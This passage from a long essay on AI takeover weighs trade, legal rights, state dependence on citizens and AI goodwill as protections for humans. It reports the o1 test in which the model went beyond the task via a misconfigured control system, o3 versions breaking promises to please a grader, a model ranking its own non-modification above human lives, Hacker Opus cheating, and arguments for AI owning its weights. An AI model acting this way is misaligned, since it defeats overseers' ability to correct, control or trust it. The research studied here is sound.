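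This reply works only if AI systems see themselves as similar to people in the relevant way. Owners have often stayed calm about a seizure when they felt sure that they belonged to a different group from the victims. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia. The federal government still drove them off their land in 1838, and white Americans went on investing as before.

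Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokee irrational. He blames it on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out, and says it made other tribes distrust American offers, which led to costly wars. He may be right about these consequences. But the Cherokee lost their land whether or not taking it was wise, so an argument about what rational AI systems would do is only limited reassurance.

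He also names three situations in which his argument would fail. A single AI might get so far ahead that it had nobody to cooperate with. AI systems might become so good at acting together that they no longer needed property to avoid conflicts. Or they might respect one another's property but not people's. The clearest case he knows of in which it was rational for one group to seize everything is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a far more powerful society suddenly met people with whom it shared no law. He therefore thinks people would be safer if AI became part of the economy gradually, while it still needed human partners.

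How gradual this will be is uncertain. Assadi gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing many more chips. He argues that recent progress has relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not expand fast enough during such an explosion. He last edited the essay in January 2026, ten months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That estimate is a reason to think Assadi's odds are too low, although METR did not find a software intelligence explosion.

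### An AI that lives on what people make

A selfish AI might also leave people alone to protect its income. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI that is much stronger than humanity and cares nothing for human welfare. If people could move to a rival AI's territory, an AI that took too much would lose its future income as they left. Even if they couldn't leave, a patient AI would, like a sensible dictator, limit what it took so that they kept producing.

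Suppose the people of a region make $100 million worth of goods a year. An AI that takes everything gets $100 million once, after which nobody has the means or the will to work. An AI that takes $40 million every year has more by the third year. Thompson's bleakest case is an AI with no long-term interest in people. People could respond by making only what they needed to survive, leaving nothing worth stealing. The AI would then do better by paying them for goods they had not yet made. Thompson takes this idea from research on bandits in precolonial Africa, who traded on credit with people they could have robbed.

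All these cases depend on people making something the AI wants. If machines on the same land could produce $1 billion in goods a year, the AI would have no reason to keep people there for the sake of $40 million. Thompson's model gives good reason for hope if a powerful AI is still short of workers, but much less after the last human job is gone, unless the AI has no better use for the land.

### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

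Salib and Goldstein want the law to make trade with people more attractive to AI systems than conflict. In their trading game, many small bargains can be worth more than one successful attack, but nobody can rely on those bargains today, because the company that made an AI system owns it and can take its earnings, forbid it to trade or delete it. The company also has a motive to replace it with one whose goals are closer to the company's own, since an AI with 80 per cent overlap is worth much more than one with 40 per cent. An AI that expects to be replaced has little to lose by rebelling.

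A promise not to delete AI systems would not be enough. People would give something up and get nothing in return, so the AI systems would expect them to break the promise when it became inconvenient. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the proposal, describes a peace based on such a promise as so fragile that a slight shift in power could end it. A contract is easier to trust because both sides gain from it and a court can enforce it.

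Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Companies already have these rights, and each right supports the others. An AI gains nothing from a contract if its owner can confiscate the payment, and it can't bargain freely with someone who may legally destroy it. In one historical example, the Portuguese Inquisition could jail rich merchants of Jewish descent and take everything they owned, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

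These rights would also give AI systems something to lose. A court can fine an AI that has money, but threats would do little to deter one that already expects to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because each of these could let them become much more powerful before people noticed. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that each AI have an inalienable right to own its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the computing power it needs to exist. That might reassure the AI, but it would make a dangerous one much harder to shut down.

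Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have had less religious conflict than others. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these studies were people of roughly equal ability who could stay useful to each other. The studies can't show how a society of machines would treat people with little left to sell.

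Even a successful bargain might leave people with only a small share of resources. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI side instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, it could expect about 90 per cent from fighting, so it would accept peace only if people kept less than a tenth. A tenth of a vastly larger economy could still support everyone in comfort, but it would not give people much control over the rest.

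The two sides would also have to agree about who would win a war. Goldstein himself argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this would be unusually hard, because people have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and understanding how they work. If people thought they had an even chance and the AI put its own chances at 95 per cent, people would demand at least 40 per cent of what was at stake and the AI would offer less than 10. In Salib and Goldstein's game, attacking is still the best response to a player who is about to attack. Legal rights could help each side believe that the other wants peace, but a serious scare might undo that belief.

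Another objection is that AI systems with property would end up owning nearly everything. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, people own the rest, and all wealth earns 20 per cent a year. AI systems reinvest all their earnings, while people spend three quarters of theirs and reinvest the rest. After about 34 years, AI systems would own half of all wealth. People would be more than five times as rich as at the start. But total wealth would have grown more than tenfold, and if land prices had risen as fast, people's wealth would buy only half as much land as before.

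*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to its proposal for companies run by AI. It replies that people would still elect governments, which could regulate AI and tax its wealth. Taxes might even discourage work less among AI systems than among people, because AI systems may not have leisure as an alternative. Salib and Goldstein add that governments often protect the property of people and companies that cannot vote, such as immigrants and foreign firms, because taxing them into ruin would end a profitable relationship.

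This reply assumes that AI systems don't get the vote. Epoch AI's highest estimate is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. About 155 million Americans voted for president in 2024. If every agent had a vote, people could be a minority of voters at the next election. Even without a vote, AI systems that owned half the economy could presumably finance campaigns, advise politicians and threaten to move their money elsewhere.

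Some supporters of AI rights do not consider this a failure. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people live alongside AI systems without violence, and are possibly rich, but lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making. Legal rights for AI might therefore protect human life best in a future where people had already given up much of what the short-path argument warns they will lose.

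### Why governments look after their citizens

People who owned little would depend on governments to tax AI wealth and share it out. Governments do a great deal for their citizens now, but they also need them. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and soldiers they needed for their wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly to explain why states came to provide schools and extend political rights. They expect AI to make states less dependent on their citizens. AI could generate most of the tax revenue, replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and draft and interpret laws that people can no longer understand.

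Duvenaud adds that countries which educated their citizens and gave them political power also had better armies. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships invested heavily in education and became democracies about two generations later.

The history supports a weaker version of this claim. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had fought in the First World War. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Schools are also doubtful evidence. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments often set up mass schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience. A state that needs its people may therefore train them to obey rather than treat them well.

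In Borretti's formula, a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either fight or withhold necessary work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate, so they rarely used their leverage. Soviet citizens did necessary work and could read, but the state watched and censored every means of communication. After full automation, people would have no necessary work to withhold and little chance against armed machines. They would also find it hard to coordinate if the state could assign a capable AI to watch each of them.

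One objection to the formula is that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services, many of which could stop for a week without being missed, and have not become less democratic. Borretti answers that the remaining workers can still stop everything. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, but workers in the other 20 per cent can paralyse the country by striking. He admits that he doesn't much like this answer, because it is hard to test. The answer implies that a country could stay free until machines took over the last vital physical work and then change abruptly. If he is right, decades of stable democracy during automation would be a poor guide to what happened afterwards.

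A generous basic income could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people now have some influence over the state because it depends on their taxes. If the state got its money from AI companies and paid it out to citizens, it would gain power over them. Duvenaud adds that unemployed people would have plenty of time to campaign for bigger payments. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population could protest all day, he expects governments would restrict protest in order to survive. Each group would also have a reason to want other groups silenced, because a larger payment for one could mean a smaller payment for the rest. He concedes that this last point is weaker if people can persuade the government to raise everyone's payment together.

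### What oil states show

Some governments get most of their money from oil rather than from their people's work, so their rulers can stay in power without investing in their people. In TIME, Drago and Laine compare this "resource curse" to an "Intelligence Curse" that AI could bring. They want ordinary people to own AI models, run them on affordable hardware and control their own data, so that the income from AI would not all flow through a few companies or the state.

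The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. His evidence suggested that oil governments avoided pressure for democracy by keeping taxes low and spending freely, and that they spent more on their security forces.

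Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. They therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

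Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil, but in that decade governments in developing countries seized control of the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Ross and Andersen found that oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely after that change. This would make sense if the danger comes from money that goes straight to the ruler. The dispute is not settled, but even Ross's side mostly shows that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. It gives much less reason to expect AI revenue to turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

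Oil states also test only part of the claim about AI. Their governments may not need taxes from their citizens, but they still need human soldiers, police officers and officials, who can mutiny or stay at home. In January 1979 oil workers' strikes and mass protests drove out the Shah of Iran, whose government had grown rich from oil. A government with automated oil fields and a robot army would not have faced the same threat. The evidence from oil could therefore understate the danger from AI, and no existing state can show by how much.

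### Pensioners who keep their votes

Retired people are a strong counterexample to the idea that governments serve only those they need. They keep their votes, and politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. Barnett and colleagues point out that public spending on people who don't work has grown for a century. In 1960 the United States had about five workers paying into Social Security for every person drawing from it. It now has fewer than three, but it still pays the pensions.

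The usual reply to the comparison with pensioners is that pensioners still live among workers. If a government cancelled all pensions, it would have to send police officers to disperse crowds that included the officers' own parents, and millions of workers would lose the pensions they were counting on. After full automation, no workers would be left to object. The effects of a fall from five workers per pensioner to three are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with no workers at all.

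The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that pensioners would lose out as soon as the last worker retired. Borretti thinks that if his own argument is wrong, the most likely reason is that institutions carry on because nobody with power wants chaos. He suggests they might last long enough for people to get through the most dangerous period. They would be more likely to last if the machines that replaced police officers and soldiers were under the authority of courts and parliaments rather than one person. Assadi is cautious about the comparison because, as he told AXRP, people have special customs about looking after the old that AI systems might not share.

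People could also keep their votes long after those votes had stopped deciding much. Duvenaud compares this to kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads with very little room to act. The British royal family has kept its palaces and a large income because the politicians who took over its power were content to let it, but in Russia the Bolsheviks shot the tsar and his family in 1918.

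## Whether AI would value human survival

If machines did all the work and filled all the armies, nobody would need people or have much reason to fear them. All of humanity might then depend on the kind of goodwill that let the British royal family keep its palaces, and would survive only if someone or something powerful wanted it to. A few owners of obedient AI might hold that power, but if AI systems pursued their own goals, the systems themselves would have to want humans to survive.

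Even weak goodwill toward people might be enough for AI to let them survive. People need very few resources compared with what machines could have if they spread through the solar system, and some optimists conclude that such machines would leave Earth alone.

### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep people alive, it would have to leave a gap for light to reach Earth. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, about 150 million km, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, whose radius r is about 6,400 km, catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr², which is r²/4d²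 of the total.

Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune he attributes to the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he will not send it to a stranger who asks for it. Yudkowsky expects an AI that does not care about people to treat Earth's sunlight the same way, because it would lose almost nothing by letting that light through but would get nothing in return.

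Arnault has given millions to charity, so he spends some money without expecting a profit. Yudkowsky accepts this but says Arnault chooses causes that matter to him. Even if Arnault gave away his money in random gifts of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. Arnault could afford a $77 cookie, but Yudkowsky thinks whether he would buy one depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

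A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could supply that much power even if the solar system were tiny. The size of the solar system therefore does not protect people unless the AI already cares about them.

The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason is that if a company built an AI that was content to sit in the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to break into a computer, but a fault in the test had kept that computer from starting. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the computer that printed out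 the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training AI on ever harder problems will produce more of this persistence.

The o1 example is good evidence that training can make a model very determined to finish its current task. It is weaker evidence that a model will want unlimited resources, since a model can be determined to finish a task without wanting more than the task requires. But the commercial argument requires only that one AI among many be very ambitious, even if the rest are modest.

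In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people who had built one superhuman AI could build another that might compete with the first. An indifferent AI might therefore find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever.

### How little care would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under Soares's post. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he doubts that indifference would be the main reason. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. He also thinks a powerful AI could guard against human rivals using less than a trillionth of its resources.

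If keeping humans alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for human survival would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like people's, and sees no good reason to be confident that none would favour the people who built it.

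He developed the point in a comment on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has been able to study, and he estimates that they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. Anyone confident that AI would not spend even a trillionth must believe that AI would be at least a million times less kind than people.

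People's treatment of animals is a mixed precedent, though. One reader replied that he loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI with the same attitude toward humans might make sure they didn't suffer but still let them die out.

Soares doubts that AI would become kind by accident. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he traces human kindness to the particular conditions in which people evolved. For example, people are good at detecting those who only pretend to care about them, so sincere care often served people better than pretense. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

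Yudkowsky has given a longer explanation along the same lines, which Christiano finds unconvincing because it lists many separate causes of human kindness. Humans might be a fluke if kindness had only one cause, but if ten things each add a little, other minds will probably have some of them, or others like them. Developers train AI to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward it for treating users well.

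Christiano concedes that evolution shaped people's feelings before they were intelligent enough to see when kindness was a waste, whereas developers keep training AI as it becomes more intelligent. He agrees that an AI's kindness would eventually disappear if it often reduced the AI's reward during training.

Even an AI that cared might care about the wrong thing. Soares thinks it fairly likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans. People preserving a forest might also decide to end the suffering of the animals in it, which would make it a different forest. An AI might similarly replace people with creatures it liked better. Christiano replies that a helper with ordinary common sense would ask people what they wanted, learn that they did not want to be replaced, and try something else. Another reader wondered why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness would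 not also have as much cruelty. Christiano agrees that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with their own, and says he is arguing only against the idea that it would have no preferences about them.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how many people would die if AI systems with unintended goals seized nearly all power. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about half of all living people would die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he had put the chance of extinction at about a third.

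The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. Machines might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect unless the AI made an effort to save them. He gives an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a slight motive to do so. This might come from its training, or from the prospect that others, perhaps aliens it met later, would reward it for keeping people alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing one another and none could risk the delay. After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 per cent.

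The other deaths would come mainly from the takeover itself. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might kill most people because it could not win safely otherwise, and a slight preference for human survival would not stop it. Greenblatt thinks fighting and failed takeover attempts would kill about a quarter of people on average, if industrial growth had not already killed everyone. He also sees a 4 per cent chance that the AI would cause extinction because it actively wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

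Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The total depends heavily on the 85 per cent, which one reader who accepted the structure of the argument put at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure and everything else unchanged, industrial growth would kill most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how likely AI is to care at all, and almost entirely agree about what indifferent AI would do.

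### Trading with ants

Grace thinks pessimists misunderstand why humans do not trade with ants when, as they sometimes do, they use the comparison to argue that a much more capable AI would not trade with humans. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or look for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so she estimates that a colony would work for about $5 a day in sugar. For that price, it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

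Ants are weak, but they are useless to people only because nobody can explain a deal to them. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Grace concludes that a large difference in power would not by itself make people useless to AI.

A reply to Grace adds that people would trade with ants only if they also couldn't make something that did the ants' work more cheaply, such as a small robot or a breed of ant that ate less. People have usually made such replacements rather than trade with animals. For example, they bred dogs from wolves to get better guards and herders.

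Grace expects AI to eventually be able to do everything people do, but notes that AI could become powerful before then. Until then, a powerful AI might find many small uses for people. Her argument is therefore most reassuring about the years before AI takes the last human job. After that, AI could build its own helpers, and it would need a different reason to deal with people.

People might still be able to trade with an AI by offering to get out of its way. Suppose poisoning an ant colony costs $20 and the ants offer to leave the house for $1. The owner saves $19 by accepting. An AI could likewise gain from people's cooperation as long as fighting them would take a lot of resources. But if the ants want $1 every year, poison is cheaper after 20 years. People would also need food and sunlight every year, so supporting them could eventually take more resources than fighting them.

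### Asking models what they prefer

Some researchers have tried to measure what AI models value by making them choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, such as saving some number of lives or receiving a sum of money. They tested 23 models on about 500 outcomes. From thousands of these choices, they calculated a score for each outcome, so that a larger gap between two scores meant the model more reliably picked the higher-scoring outcome.

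To compare lives in different countries, they assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Suppose N lives in country A score ln N + 2 and N lives in country B score ln N. One life in A then scores 2, the same as about 7.4 lives in B. Using this method, they found that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, a ranking its developers presumably had not intended.

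Later work casts doubt on how stable such values are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of choice to five models, using 50 outcomes. Each model made 122,500 choices, some while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script, and some with no task at all.

The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two tasks, and they generally put saving a life above receiving money. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another, and the amount of money it treated as equal to a human life could nearly double.

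Human life and self-preservation matter most here, and they were among the least stable subjects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the least stable of the five models, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the most stable. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that values become more stable as models become more capable.

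Stated preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of work samples without knowing which sample served the outcome the model had scored higher. They called more than half of the pairs a tie, and overall the models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, including saving lives. This makes GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities less alarming, but it also means that if a model chooses to save a person in a questionnaire, that is little reason to expect it to make an effort to save one.

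### Pleasing the grader

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which a grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used training documents rather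 than stating the preferences in the instructions because models often recognise such a statement as a test.

The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap between the two conditions thus grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 late in training. On coding tasks, later versions also tended more to favour the grader over users and developers, although the strength of this trend varied by task.

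If this pattern carries over to more capable models, it weakens Christiano's hope that training an AI to be kind would leave it with some kindness. An AI might treat people well only because it expected a good score. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to behave least predictably where there is no grader, or where the grader can no longer affect it. After a takeover, people would be unable to grade anything. A model that wanted high scores for their own sake might even seize the grading process, and could then give itself full marks without any people.

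OpenAI gives its models safety training before releasing them, so these results do not describe the o3 that the public used. But safety training might only teach a model what graders want in particular situations, in which case the model would pass more tests without caring more about people.

### Which traits training spreads

Training can also spread traits that nobody is trying to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's frequency changes by Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, w is how strongly training favours that answer, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if training favours answers with the trait more, on average, than answers without it, even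 if the grader never checks for the trait.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and training happens to favour those answers by a factor of 1.5. After one round, the share of flattering answers is 0.2 × 1.5 divided by (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8), or about 27 per cent. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from this equation closely matched what happened in the language models they trained.

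Small effects add up over a long training run. If half of a model's answers show concern for people and training favours those answers by 1 per cent each round, more than 99 per cent will show it after 500 rounds, whereas fewer than 1 per cent will if training disfavours them by the same amount. Both Christiano's hope and his concession are consistent with this arithmetic. Kindness would probably survive training if it hardly reduced the model's reward, but a small, regular reduction might be enough to remove it.

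*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training would favour reward-seeking. Suppose an AI trains on 100 kinds of task, each with a trick that helps only with that kind, but working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can then come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Concern for people might also help with many kinds of task, but only where the grader checks for it.

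Some bad habits have spread less than these theories might suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks whenever it could. But it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

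An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to recommend theft and violence and praise Hitler. Yudkowsky and others saw some hope in this, because if training a model on one bad behavior could make it bad in general, training it on a few good ones might make it good in general. Hacker Opus is a reason to doubt this, because its ethics depended on whether it thought it was being scored. An AI that ran a power grid might think of the job as one long graded task, in which the score measured electricity and not the survival of the people who used it.

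### How much today's models can tell us

All these experiments involve models that people can still switch off, retrain or replace. A model that treats people well in this position may do so because it cares about them, because it expects a reward, or because it has never had a realistic chance to do anything else. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe but has never been offered the chance.

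A much stronger AI might also change its values by thinking about them. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one sceptic predicted that such an AI would lose its concern for existing people. If it thought hard about kindness, it might decide that it owed them nothing special and make better creatures instead. Another participant replied that an AI with any kindness would notice where this reasoning was leading and stop, as a person would refuse a pill that would make them want to kill their family. That seems right if the AI could foresee the result, but people often change their values in small steps, each of which seems reasonable at the time.

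The evidence from current models therefore shows what could go wrong better than it shows that things will go well. If training makes today's models side with a grader against their developers, similar training could plausibly do the same to stronger models, and developers can look for it. A model's choice to save human lives in a questionnaire reveals little about an AI that no longer needs anyone's approval. But the same evidence gives little support to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would not care at all. Current models have absorbed a lot of human moral thinking, and nobody has shown that more training would remove all of it.

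### Alive but not in charge

An AI could spare people without leaving them any control. Greenblatt expects the survivors of a takeover to be disempowered, and he notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter.

The survivors could still be rich. A trillionth of the Sun's output would give each of eight billion people about 20 times as much energy as the average person uses now. But Earth receives about 450 trillionths, so an AI that left people only one trillionth would not leave them the planet they have now. If it left them a billionth, they could keep all of Earth's sunlight and still have more than that amount left over, but the AI would decide what happened to everything else.

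Many pet dogs live like this on a smaller scale. They have food, medical care and owners who love them, but the owners decide where they live and whether they have puppies. Soares points out that people still keep horses, which they no longer need for work, because they enjoy having them around. Those owners don't usually let their horses make the decisions either.

Christiano thinks handing control to AI would probably be a mistake even if nobody died, and Soares cares more about who shapes the distant future than about whether a few survivors live comfortably. Another participant in their discussion objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. To those people, it would matter enormously whether a takeover left survivors, even though humanity would lose control either way.

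To keep control, people would need an AI that cared about their decisions as well as their lives, and that would let them overrule it even when it thought they were wrong. An AI that valued only their survival would have good reason to stop them from ever building another AI, since the new one might try to kill them. People could then live safely and comfortably for thousands of years without being able to reverse the takeover.
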